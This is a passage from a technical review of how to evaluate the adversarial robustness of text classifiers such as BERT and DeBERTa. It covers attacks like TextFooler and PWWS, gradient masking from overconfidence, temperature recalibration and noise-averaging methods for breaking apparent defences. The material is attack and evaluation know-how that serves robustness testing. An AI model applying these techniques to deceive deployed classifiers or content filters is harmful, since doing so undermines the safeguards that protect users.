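| PWWS | 20.4% → 26.1% | 11.8% → 9.3% |
| BAE | 31.4% → 34.7% | 30.2% → 31.5% |

On film reviews, accuracy rose by 17.3 points against DeepWordBug but only 4.6 against TextFooler. On tweets, the model became slightly less accurate against TextFooler and PWWS. A developer who tested only with DeepWordBug would have reported a large gain on both datasets, and most of it would not have carried over to synonym attacks.

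An attack that wasn't used in training can still resemble one that was. For instance, training on PWWS examples prepares a model for much of what TextFooler does, since both replace words with synonyms. A different kind of change, such as misspellings, would test that model harder. The attack used in training is still worth including, since a model that fails against it has learned little from that training.

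### How large a gain has to be

Adversarial accuracy measured on a sample of texts has a standard error, the typical distance between the sample's score and the score on all such texts:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the adversarial accuracy and $n$ is the number of texts. At 20% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points with 1,000 texts and 2.8 with 200. The true score for this attack will usually lie within two standard errors of the measured one, so if a model scores 20% on 200 texts, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 26%. The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain still. If each model is tested on its own 1,000 texts, a gain has to exceed about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

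Attacking both models on the same texts allows a more sensitive, paired test. Let $b$ be the number of texts that only the trained model gets right under attack and $c$ the number that only the untrained model gets right. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose training raises adversarial accuracy from 20% to 23% on 1,000 texts. Let $b$ be the number of texts that only the trained model gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the original model gets right. If $b$ is 50 and $c$ is 20, the standard error of the gain is 0.8 points and the 3-point gain is convincing. If $b$ is 150 and $c$ is 120, the standard error is 1.6 points and the same gain could be chance. Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each text, or at least $b$ and $c$, along with the two averages.

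In Li and Xu's ranking, SAFER, InfoBERT, FreeLB and TAVAT all scored between 31.0% and 31.8% under TextFooler on AG News, so their order could easily change with another sample. The 12.9-point lead of FreeLB++ is about six standard errors, far too large for the choice of texts to explain.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, argue for attacking the entire test set. This stops researchers from picking a favourable sample, but it adds little precision on a small dataset. At 20% accuracy, attacking all 1,066 MR test sentences gives a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 for a sample of 1,000. The gain would be much greater on IMDB, which has 25,000 test reviews, but Si and Zhang's team found the attack too slow and used 488. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses 500 IMDB reviews in one comparison, which gives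 a standard error of 1.8 points at the same accuracy.

Robustness varies between training runs, and testing on more texts doesn't remove that variation. Si and Zhang's team trained three RoBERTa models for IMDB that differed only in their random seeds. Their clean accuracies were within half a point of each other, but their accuracies under fresh PWWS attacks were 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2%. A researcher who trained one ordinary model and one defended model could measure a gain of 11.5 points from a useless defence. Training each version at least five times and comparing the averages reduces this risk.

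Li and Xu's team report one score per defence and no spread between training runs. FreeLB++ came first on both datasets under TextFooler and under TextBugger, an attack that combines misspellings with word replacements. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain all four results, but repeated runs would give a better estimate of its lead.

### Why average query counts mislead

A model that takes more queries to attack is not always more robust, although many papers also report query counts on the theory that a robust model takes longer to fool. On AG News, TextFooler used an average of 583 queries against RanMASK and 419 against FreeLB++, although FreeLB++'s adversarial accuracy was 13.6 points higher. TextBugger used fewer queries against ASCC than against undefended BERT (307 and 321), even though ASCC's accuracy was 37.0% and BERT's was 23.5%.

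Papers count different attacks when they report the average number of queries. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) averages over successful attacks only, which can make a more robust model look worse. Suppose an attack fools a model without adversarial training on ten texts, using 100 queries on nine of them and 1,000 on the last. The average is 190. If adversarial training makes the model resist the attack on the last text and changes nothing else, the average drops to 100.

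Including failed attacks in the average query count doesn't solve the problem, because the average then depends on when the attack stops. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which is about images, also reports averages that count every failure as 10,000 queries. With a limit of 20,000, each failure could count twice as much. A greedy attack may also stop early because no replacement changes the model's score, which keeps the query count low even though the model is no easier to fool.

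A few difficult inputs can also dominate the average number of queries. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an attack that tried to make an image classifier choose a particular wrong class needed a median of 4,854 queries, but still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000. The median is less sensitive to such cases. It is better still to report the success rate at several query limits, as *BufferSearch* (2023) does for text attacks. This shows what an attacker could achieve with a given number of queries, and whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

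### Old attacks in new tests

Most tests still use attacks from 2018 to 2020. Wang and Lin report that the TextAttack library includes only methods developed before 2021 and that OpenAttack, another widely used library, stops at 2020, so they used TextFooler and TextBugger. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which detects altered texts, tests against TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, and calls all four state of the art. *S-GBT* uses the genetic attack, PWWS and PSO.

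Testing against old attacks makes new results easier to compare with earlier ones, and a model that fails against them clearly isn't robust. Passing is less informative, because researchers have had years to develop defences against them. Most of these attacks change one word at a time and are guided by the model's probabilities. A defence may succeed by exploiting these patterns and still fail against an attack that rewrites the whole sentence.

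Newer attacks use language models to write the altered text. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one model proposes adversarial sentences and another rates their similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The ratings guide the next attempt, up to a fixed number of rounds. A higher similarity threshold makes it harder to succeed within that limit, so the robustness score still depends on the tester's settings. Anyone who uses such an attack should report the models, the maximum number of rounds and the threshold.

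### Testing several kinds of change

A single attack tests only one kind of weakness. In their 2023 proposal, Chen and colleagues test eight kinds of change separately. Three alter characters, through typing errors, lookalike letters or spellings that sound the same. Three alter words, through dictionary synonyms, words a language model predicts from the context, or different grammatical forms. Of the last two, one rearranges the sentence and the other adds irrelevant text at the end. A developer can choose the changes that matter for the application, such as typing errors for a customer-service system.

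Chen and colleagues make at least 100 altered versions of each text at each level of change and report two scores. The average score is the share of versions the model gets right, and the worst-case score is the share of texts for which it gets every version right. For RoBERTa on short film reviews with random typing errors at the lightest level, the average score was 90.1% and the worst-case score was 35.5%. A user who makes a few typing errors will usually get the right answer, but someone who keeps trying variations will often find one that the model gets wrong. At heavier levels, the worst-case score fell almost to zero, too low to distinguish between models, while the average stayed above 50%.

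The framework also compares random changes with changes aimed at the words that most affect the model's probabilities. At the lightest level, the model's worst-case score was 66.3% with targeted typing errors and 35.5% with random ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that concentrating on a few important words narrows the search too much. A tester who ran only the targeted attack would have overestimated the model's robustness by more than 30 points.

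Eight scores give a developer more to act on than one, but each is only as reliable as the search that produced it. It is better to report them separately, because combining them into a single number would hide a serious weakness behind good results elsewhere. The random changes are also useful when a model's probabilities hardly move, since choosing them doesn't depend on those probabilities.

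## Checking whether extreme confidence has stopped the attack

If a model's scores hardly change, a word attack can fail even on a text that has many adversarial examples. This is gradient masking, in which the model still makes the errors but its scores give the attack no usable signal. The term comes from work on image classifiers, where attacks follow gradients.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

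*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine image defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and attacks adapted to each defence broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and one of them was Mądry and colleagues' version.

Athalye and colleagues found three reasons why a defence's gradients can be useless to an attacker. Some defences include a step that has no usable gradient or causes the arithmetic to break down. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes each time. Others chain so many computations together that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Extreme confidence makes the arithmetic break down because it produces numbers that a computer rounds to exactly 0 or 1.

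An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities produced by another network. Training divides the logits by a temperature, and at a temperature of 100 the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. The finished network runs without the division, so it is extremely confident. A standard attack succeeded only 0.45% of the time. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) restored the division by 100, made two other small changes to the attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. The same attack succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, so the defence had not made the network any safer.

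Croce and Hein (2020) isolated the effect of logit size in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* by dividing a published image classifier's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so all the versions made identical predictions. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack achieved little, but it found many more errors after the division.

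### How temperature hides the important words

A temperature $T$ enters the softmax function as a divisor:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a negative review a gap of 3.5, and deleting the word "dull" reduces it to 2.5. At a temperature of 1, the confidence falls from 0.971 to 0.924, and TextFooler ranks "dull" as important. At a temperature of 0.1, the gaps are in effect 35 and 25. Both confidences are so close to 1 that single precision, the 32-bit number format most models use, stores them as exactly 1. TextFooler can then no longer rank "dull" above "the", although the classifier's prediction is the same at both temperatures.

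A very high temperature has a milder effect. At a temperature of one million, the two confidences are about 0.50000088 and 0.50000063. Near 0.5, single precision can distinguish numbers about 0.00000006 apart, so the drop is still visible. In an underconfident model, small differences between words disappear before large ones do. Deleting a word that changed the gap by only 0.1, for example, might leave the stored confidence unchanged.

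With two classes, rounding explains the whole effect on TextFooler. A larger gap between the two logits means higher confidence at any temperature, so with exact arithmetic the attack would rank the words in the same order and choose the same replacements. With three or more classes, temperature can also change the order, because it changes how much the less likely classes affect the confidence.

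### The same model with three levels of confidence

Raina and colleagues tested this on text by training DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews three times with different random seeds, then raising or lowering its confidence by changing the temperature after training. They also trained it with Danskin's descent direction, a form of adversarial training. They attacked every model with four attacks from the TextAttack library at their default settings. The table gives adversarial accuracy, along with average confidence on unaltered reviews.

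| Model | Confidence | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary, confidence lowered | 50.00007% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% | 31.2% |
| Ordinary, confidence raised | 99.98% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 37.7% |
| Danskin's descent direction | 99.97% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% | 39.2% |

The first three rows describe the same trained model, and the label it gives each text is the same in all three. The rise from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler is therefore only apparent robustness. That is a gain of 36.6 points, while no standard training method in the experiment added more than 5.

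TextFooler still had a 39% success rate against the overconfident model, down from 80%. Some reviews have logits close enough together for the confidence to stay below 1, and sometimes a single replacement changes the prediction without any guidance from the scores. Such replacements may also explain why BAE lost so little, but the experiment didn't test this.

To see how the attack went wrong, Raina and colleagues compared how it ranked the words of each review before and after they raised the model's confidence. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. The correlation varied a lot between reviews, and for many of them the new order was almost unrelated to the old one.

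The size of the effect depends on the dataset. On AG News, raising the confidence increased DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%, close to its clean accuracy of 93.8%. Lowering the confidence instead increased it to 59.2%, a much bigger change than on film reviews. On tweets labelled by emotion, raising the confidence increased accuracy only from 5.8% to 16.6%. The film-review result also held for two other models, as accuracy rose from 17.0% to 53.6% for RoBERTa and from 21.0% to 45.8% for BERT.

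### How training can produce extreme confidence

The Danskin model's overconfidence was unintended. Its training method comes from a paper by Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023). *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* shows that ordinary adversarial training can step in the wrong direction, because reducing the loss on one worst-case version of an input can increase it on another that was just as bad.

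Suppose a model has two parameters, and two altered versions of a review tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss is (1, 2) for one version and (1, −2) for the other. A small step in the direction (−1, −2), directly against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3. The worst-case loss has gone up. Danskin's descent direction instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

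$$\min_{\alpha} \left\lVert \sum_m \alpha_m g_m \right\rVert, \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0, \qquad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1$$

Here $g_m$ is the gradient for version $m$ and $\alpha_m$ is its weight. With equal weights the average is (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. On a standard set of small images, Latorre and colleagues found that their method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and made training more stable. PGD still gave better results for networks with one common design.

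For text, Raina and colleagues made three altered versions of each input by shifting its embeddings, with three PGD steps for each version. The method then applies gradient normalisation, which divides the combined gradient by its length before updating the parameters, so every update starts from a gradient of the same length. PGD also divides a gradient by its length, but it uses the result to shift the embeddings. Gradient clipping, a more common technique, shortens a gradient only if its length exceeds a set limit.

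The researchers then varied this one step, both in Danskin training and in ordinary training without adversarial examples. The last column gives confidence on reviews altered by PWWS.

| Training | Parameter gradient | Clean accuracy | Confidence, original reviews | Confidence, altered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danskin | Normalised | 87.9% | 99.97% | 99.91% |
| Danskin | Clipped | 88.3% | 97.2% | 86.1% |
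| Danskin | Unchanged | 88.2% | 97.0% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary | Normalised | 88.6% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| Ordinary | Clipped | 88.9% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 89.0% | 97.1% | 86.0% |

The overconfidence came from gradient normalisation, not from Danskin's weighted average. Ordinary training with normalised gradients scored 47.2% under TextFooler, almost 30 points more than without normalisation, even though it used no adversarial examples. The likely reason is that normalisation keeps the gradient at full length even after the model classifies a batch of texts correctly with high confidence, when the gradient would normally become very small. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart.

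Average confidence would have revealed the problem, whereas clean accuracy hardly changed. A model that is right 88% of the time but 99.97% confident on average needs checking before anyone trusts its score under attack.

An easy task can have the same effect without gradient normalisation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes undefended image classifiers that check whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One of them, trained only on clear examples, was so confident that the gradient was exactly zero at the start of the attack for all 1,000 test images. With the usual loss, the attack never fooled this network, even when it could set every pixel to any value. No classifier can withstand an attack that strong, because the attacker could draw a different bubble. When the researchers switched to a loss based on the difference between the logits, the unlimited attack reduced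 the network's accuracy from 100% to zero.

In the paper's example of this failure, one image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. That gap of 97.8 gives the wrong class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. Ordinary single-precision numbers go down only to about $10^{-38}$, so the computer treated the probability as zero. The gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities. Both were (1, 0), so the gradient was zero too. A similar image with a gap of 36.6 still had a tiny but usable gradient.

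### Recalibrating the model before the attack

The attacker, or a developer testing a defence, can reverse the inflation by dividing the logits by a suitable temperature. The procedure is:

1. Set aside labelled texts that are in neither the training set nor the test set.
2. Find the temperature that gives the correct labels of these texts the highest probability, by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

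$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid x_i; T)$$

3. Check that the average confidence on these texts is now close to the model's accuracy.
4. Divide the model's logits by $T_a$ and attack this rescaled version.
5. Give the resulting texts to the original model, and calculate adversarial accuracy from its answers.
6. Do the same for the model without the defence, and compare the two scores.

Suppose the model classifies ten held-out reviews, each with a gap of 35 in favour of the predicted class, and gets nine right. At a temperature of 1, the nine correct predictions add almost nothing to the loss, but the wrong one adds 35. The loss is lowest when the confidence is 90%, which means reducing the gap to 2.2 with a temperature of about 16. In the earlier example, deleting "dull" reduced the gap from 35 to 25. At the new temperature, the same deletion would lower the confidence from 0.90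 to 0.83, which the attack could detect.

The held-out texts must include some that the model gets wrong. If it gets all of them right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so fitting the temperature makes the model even more confident.

Recalibrating gives the attack better information without changing the task. The original and rescaled models rank the classes in the same order, so the same texts fool both. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) makes the same point about guard models, which check text for harmful content. When the threshold between safe and harmful is 50%, a single temperature can't change their answers, so it can't make them more consistent across paraphrases. With a different threshold, it can change them. For example, if a text's harmful score is 1.5 higher than its safe score, a filter that blocks text above 80% would block it at a temperature of 1 (82%)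 but not at a temperature of 2 (68%). Step 5 therefore matters for any system that uses a threshold other than 50%.

For the film-review models, recalibration removed most of the gains. Each cell gives adversarial accuracy before and after it.

| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% → 17.8% | 20.4% → 20.5% | 20.1% → 20.1% | 31.4% → 31.4% |
| Ordinary, confidence raised | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% | 37.7% → 31.4% |
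| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% | 33.7% → 32.4% |
| Danskin, normalised gradients | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% | 39.2% → 31.8% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0% → 17.7% | 64.5% → 25.2% | 67.0% → 25.7% | 39.9% → 33.7% |
| PGD | 19.9% → 19.9% | 26.7% → 26.7% | 26.1% → 26.1% | 33.7% → 33.7% |

After recalibration, Danskin training's lead over ordinary training under TextFooler shrank from 38.7 points to 0.5. Danskin training's recalibrated score had a standard deviation of 3 points across the three training runs, so the half-point lead could easily be chance. Three runs are also too few to tell whether its lead of almost 3 points under PWWS and DeepWordBug is real.

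Plain PGD training kept its gains of about 2 points under TextFooler and 6 under PWWS and DeepWordBug. Adding DeepWordBug's examples to the training data also kept its benefit. So adversarial training doesn't always mask gradients, and recalibration doesn't reduce every score. The ordinary model shows this too. It was already overconfident, at 97% confidence and 89% accuracy, but its scores were still precise enough for the attacks. (The paper also reports ASCC and FreeLB with normalised gradients, but some of those figures repeat the ones for training without them, so they are not reliable evidence.)

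Danskin training produced a real gain when the search for altered versions took more steps. The table shows the scores before and after recalibration. The ordinary model scored about 20% under both attacks.

| Versions per text | PGD steps | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.5% → 31.1% | 61.7% → 32.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.1% → 31.2% | 44.5% → 30.9% |
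| 5 | 5 | 50.6% → 28.1% | 54.0% → 28.0% |
| 5 | 7 | 31.7% → 29.9% | 35.0% → 31.6% |

The setting with three versions and three steps scored highest before recalibration and lowest after it, so a developer who tuned the method on the uncorrected scores would have picked the least robust model. With five versions and five steps, the uncorrected PWWS score had a standard deviation of 21 points across training runs, so the amount of masking can depend heavily on the random seed.

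These recalibrated results for Danskin training cover only DeBERTa on film reviews. On AG News, Danskin training scored 88.1% under TextFooler before recalibration, and it is unclear how much of that would remain after it. Raina and colleagues tested only small classifiers and left out several newer kinds of defence.

### When the simple fit fails

Fitting a temperature didn't work for the model with lowered confidence. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8% at normal confidence, 21.0% with lowered confidence, and 21.9% after the fit. Raina and colleagues explain that the right temperature for such a model lies between 0 and 1, a narrow range for a search that moves in small steps, whereas for an overconfident model it could be any value above 1.

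The failure was easy to detect because average confidence after the fit was 50.00004%, slightly lower than before, while the model's accuracy was 89%. Searching over the logarithm of the temperature should fix this, because one millionth is then no harder to reach than one million. The loss has a single lowest point, so the search can't get stuck in the wrong place.

Raina and colleagues used another remedy, which searches directly for the temperature at which the attack does best:

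$$T_a = \arg\min_T Q(T)$$

$Q(T)$ is the adversarial accuracy on held-out texts when the logits given to the attack are divided by $T$. The program first multiplies the temperature by ten and checks whether the accuracy falls, to decide whether to search higher or lower values. It then narrows the range in up to ten rounds. The researchers used only DeepWordBug for this search, but the resulting temperature also worked for the other attacks. For the underconfident model, accuracy fell to 17.8% under TextFooler and from 32.2% to 22.0% under DeepWordBug. For the overconfident models, the search did about as well as the simple fit.

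The search is much slower because it runs a complete attack at every temperature it tries. It is also reliable only if adversarial accuracy has a single low point as the temperature changes, which was roughly true in these experiments. It is simpler to attack the model at several widely spaced temperatures and count a text as misclassified if any attack succeeds. Every success is genuine because temperature doesn't affect the labels the model predicts. The model without the defence needs the same number of attempts.

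Other recalibration methods are less suitable. Platt scaling fits more than one number and can change the order of the classes, so texts that fool the recalibrated model may not fool the original. With Platt scaling, the Danskin model scored 38.8% under TextFooler, with a standard deviation of 32 points across training runs. Histogram binning sorts confidences into groups and gives each group a single value, which removes the small differences the attack needs.

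An attack can also avoid the problem by using a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the logits. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio for models with at least three classes:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{l_y - \max_{i \ne y} l_i}{l_{(1)} - l_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the denominator is the largest logit minus the third-largest. If the logits are 6, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the value is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1), or −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives −20/50, so the value doesn't change. With two classes, as in the ballot experiment, the numerator alone is enough to rank words. In the earlier example, the numerator falls from 35 to 25 when the attack deletes "dull", and rounding doesn't hide the drop. Recalibration is still useful with a ready-made attack that expects probabilities.

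### Testing without access to the logits

A developer testing their own model can always read its logits, but an outside tester may see only probabilities or labels. Full-precision probabilities are almost as good, because the logarithm of the ratio between two of them gives the gap between their logits. Rounding destroys this information. If a service reports four decimal places, any gap above about 10 appears as a confidence of 1.0000.

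Fitting a temperature is also more practical for an outsider because it needs the model's output only on ordinary texts. Searching for the most damaging temperature involves sending many altered copies of the same text, and Raina and colleagues note that a service is more likely to detect and block such queries.

With labels alone, there is nothing to recalibrate. One option is a transfer attack, since examples found on another model don't depend on the target's scores. Raina and colleagues altered reviews to fool the ordinary DeBERTa model and then gave them to the Danskin model:

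| Test of the Danskin model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| Examples from the ordinary model | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| Direct attack after recalibration | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 31.8% |

The transferred TextFooler examples lowered the score by only 4 points, while recalibration lowered it by 38. Transfer attacks were also weak against Si and colleagues' undefended BERT models.

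Transferred examples can still reveal a problem with a direct attack. They are normally much less effective than a direct attack, which can adapt to the model. With PWWS and DeepWordBug they were more effective, so something had to be wrong with the direct attack. But a direct attack can outperform transfer and still be unsound. BAE did better directly than by transfer, even though the direct attack also overstated the model's robustness.

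Another check is to run an attack that uses only the model's labels. Changing the temperature doesn't affect this attack, so inflated confidence can't stop it. If it finds more errors than an attack that follows the same rules but also sees the confidence scores, the scores are misleading. If it finds few errors, that may be because labels provide so little information, as when TextFooler attacked the classifier of abusive tweets. The safest way to measure the robustness of a model that reveals only labels is to count a text as misclassified if any available attack succeeds, whether direct or transferred.

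### Defences that add noise

Randomness can also hide which words matter. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFooler, a defence that does this deliberately. AdvFooler adds small random numbers to the values passing through the classifier's layers each time the classifier runs. It needs no training, and the developer chooses the largest amount of noise that lowers clean accuracy by at most one point.

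On IMDB, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1%, while FreeLB training reached 28.9%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 11.4% without a defence to 63.7% with AdvFooler and 29.8% with FreeLB. Noise can also make adversarial training look better than it is. Adding the noise to a BERT model trained with FreeLB on AG News raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2%.

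Hoang and colleagues prove that, for small amounts of noise, each word's importance score varies around the score it would have without the defence. An attacker can therefore recover the original scores by repeating each query and averaging the results. Suppose two words have importance scores of 0.14 and 0.04, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.10. A single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Averaging 25 measurements of each word reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, and the order is then wrong about once in 5,000 tries.

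The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test such an attacker, so we don't know how much of AdvFooler's gain is real. Some of it may be real, because noise can turn a narrow error back into a correct answer. But noise that rarely changes the prediction on ordinary text probably leaves many of the model's other errors in place.

Recalibration doesn't solve this problem, since dividing the logits by a temperature shrinks the noise and the useful differences together. The remedy is to average over many runs at every step of the attack, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised image defences. A tester should keep increasing the number of runs until adversarial accuracy stops falling. This takes many more queries. TextFooler used an average of 439 per IMDB review against the undefended BERT model, and repeating each one 25 times would take about 11,000. A query limit designed for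 ordinary models could therefore end the attack too early to test the defence fairly.

Label-only attacks aren't a reliable check on a noisy model either. Hoang and colleagues tried one that starts with a heavily altered text the model gets wrong, then moves it back towards the original while the model still gets it wrong. Under this attack, BERT's accuracy was 58.3% without the defence and between 78.8% and 85.7% with different amounts of noise. Near the point where the prediction changes, the noise alone can flip the label, so the attack may end with a text that the model usually gets right. To avoid counting these texts as successful attacks, the researchers ran the model on each final text five times and took the most common answer.

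### Warning signs in the results

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradient masking may explain a good score. Each has a rough equivalent for text:

| Sign in an image test | Equivalent for text |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a longer search | Changing random words works as well as changing the highest-ranked ones |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | Transferred examples or a label-only attack beat an attack that uses the scores |
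| An attack with no limit on its changes still fails | The attack fails even when it may replace every word with any other |
| Random sampling finds errors that the attack misses | Random replacements find errors that the attack misses |
| A looser limit doesn't help the attack | Letting the attack change more words doesn't help it |

One of the ballot classifiers showed the last sign clearly. Under the attack with the usual loss, its accuracy rose from 17% to 65% as the permitted change to each pixel became four times larger. A stronger attack can't make a classifier more accurate, so the search must have been failing.

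A warning sign can have causes other than extreme confidence. Chen and colleagues, for example, suspected a narrow search when random typing errors were more effective than targeted ones. Recalibrating the model and repeating the attack would show whether extreme confidence also contributed.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the absence of all five signs doesn't prove that a defence is free of gradient masking, though many researchers treat it as proof. They are mainly concerned with defences that add noise, which can show none of the signs and still fail against an attack designed for them. A text classifier that adds noise therefore needs a test with averaged scores, even if its other results look normal.

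## Judging high-temperature training before and after recalibration

High-temperature training divides a classifier's logits by a large number during training and needs no adversarial examples. When Wang and Lin timed it on RoBERTa, it added at most about 10% to the training time, while PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT made training two to ten times slower. It also appears to make models much more robust in published tests, but the measured gain depends heavily on whether the testers recalibrated the models before attacking them.

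### What a high temperature does to a model

Raina and colleagues proposed the method as a defence for text classifiers. They train the model to minimise

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{l_y/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

where $l_y$ is the correct class's logit and $T$ is a temperature such as 200. After training, the model runs without the division.

Suppose a two-class model gives a review a logit gap of 3.5 for the correct class. At a temperature of 1, its confidence is 97% and the loss is almost zero. At a temperature of 200, the same gap gives a confidence of only 50.4%, so training keeps pushing the logits apart, and the gap would have to grow to 700 to reach 97%. If the finished model is then used at a temperature of 1, that gap makes it extremely overconfident, as the networks in defensive distillation were.

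Raina and colleagues suggest that a wider gap between the logits is harder for an attack to close, and they found that the logits did spread much further apart after training at a temperature of 100. But a wider gap makes the model more robust only if the gap grows by a larger factor than the effect of changing a word. If a model multiplied all its logits by 200, deleting the word "dull" would reduce the gap from 700 to 500 instead of from 3.5 to 2.5, and the same altered texts would still fool it.

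High temperatures might achieve this by changing which texts the model learns from most. In a two-class model, the gradient each text produces on the logits is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. At a temperature of 1, a misclassified review with a logit gap of −1 produces a gradient about 25 times as large as a correctly classified one with a gap of 3.5. At a temperature of 200, the two gradients are almost equal, so the model keeps widening the gap on reviews it already gets right. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) derives a similar effect for image classifiers. Raina and colleagues say their own explanation still needs rigorous study.

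Dividing the logits by a high temperature also makes the gradients smaller, so Raina and colleagues combined it with gradient normalisation, which kept clean accuracy at 87.6% instead of 85.1%. This makes the results harder to interpret, because gradient normalisation causes overconfidence by itself.

### How much of the gain survives

Raina and colleagues tested DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. Each cell gives adversarial accuracy before and after recalibration, averaged over three training runs.

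| Training | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% → 17.8% | 20.4% → 20.5% | 20.1% → 20.1% | 31.4% → 31.4% |
| Normalised gradients | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% | 33.7% → 32.4% |
| Normalised gradients, temperature 200 | 56.6% → 26.8% | 61.0% → 31.5% | 67.2% → 35.2% | 38.9% → 35.8% |

Under TextFooler, high-temperature training appeared to add 39 points to the ordinary model's score, but only 9 remained after recalibration. The other 30 were apparent robustness, and gradient normalisation alone could account for most of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much masking the temperature causes by itself.

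The gain that remains after recalibration looks real, though its size is uncertain. The recalibrated TextFooler score had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across the three runs, so the standard error of the average is about 2.6 points. But the recalibrated score was higher than the ordinary model's under all four attacks, and at every training temperature tested from 10 to 2,000. BERT and RoBERTa also improved, by about 6 points each under TextFooler at a temperature of 100. Doubling the length of ordinary training didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from extra training.

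A transfer attack would have exposed the problem with the uncorrected score. TextFooler examples made for a model trained at the normal temperature reduced the high-temperature model's accuracy to 46.9%, while attacking the model directly reduced it only to 56.6%. A direct attack should normally reduce accuracy more than a transfer attack, and it did so after recalibration.

Raina and colleagues also combined the high temperature with adversarial training and concluded that the two complement each other. Adding the high temperature to PGD raised the recalibrated score under TextFooler from 17.7% to 24.6%, and adding it to ASCC raised the score from 15.1% to 27.4%. But the high temperature alone reached 26.8%, so adding PGD or ASCC to it brought little or nothing. Adding DeepWordBug's examples didn't help much either (26.9%).

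### Where the method helps

The benefit varied across datasets. The next table gives DeBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack after recalibration, at four training temperatures. A dash marks an unreported result. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Training texts | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
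|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 38.8% | 43.9% | – | 35.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 8,500 | 18.8% | 23.2% | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 5.4% | 9.2% | – | 9.0% |
| AG News, about a tenth | 10,000 | 32.3% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 30.3% |
| Tweets by emotion | 16,000 | 6.5% | – | 6.4% | 7.6% |
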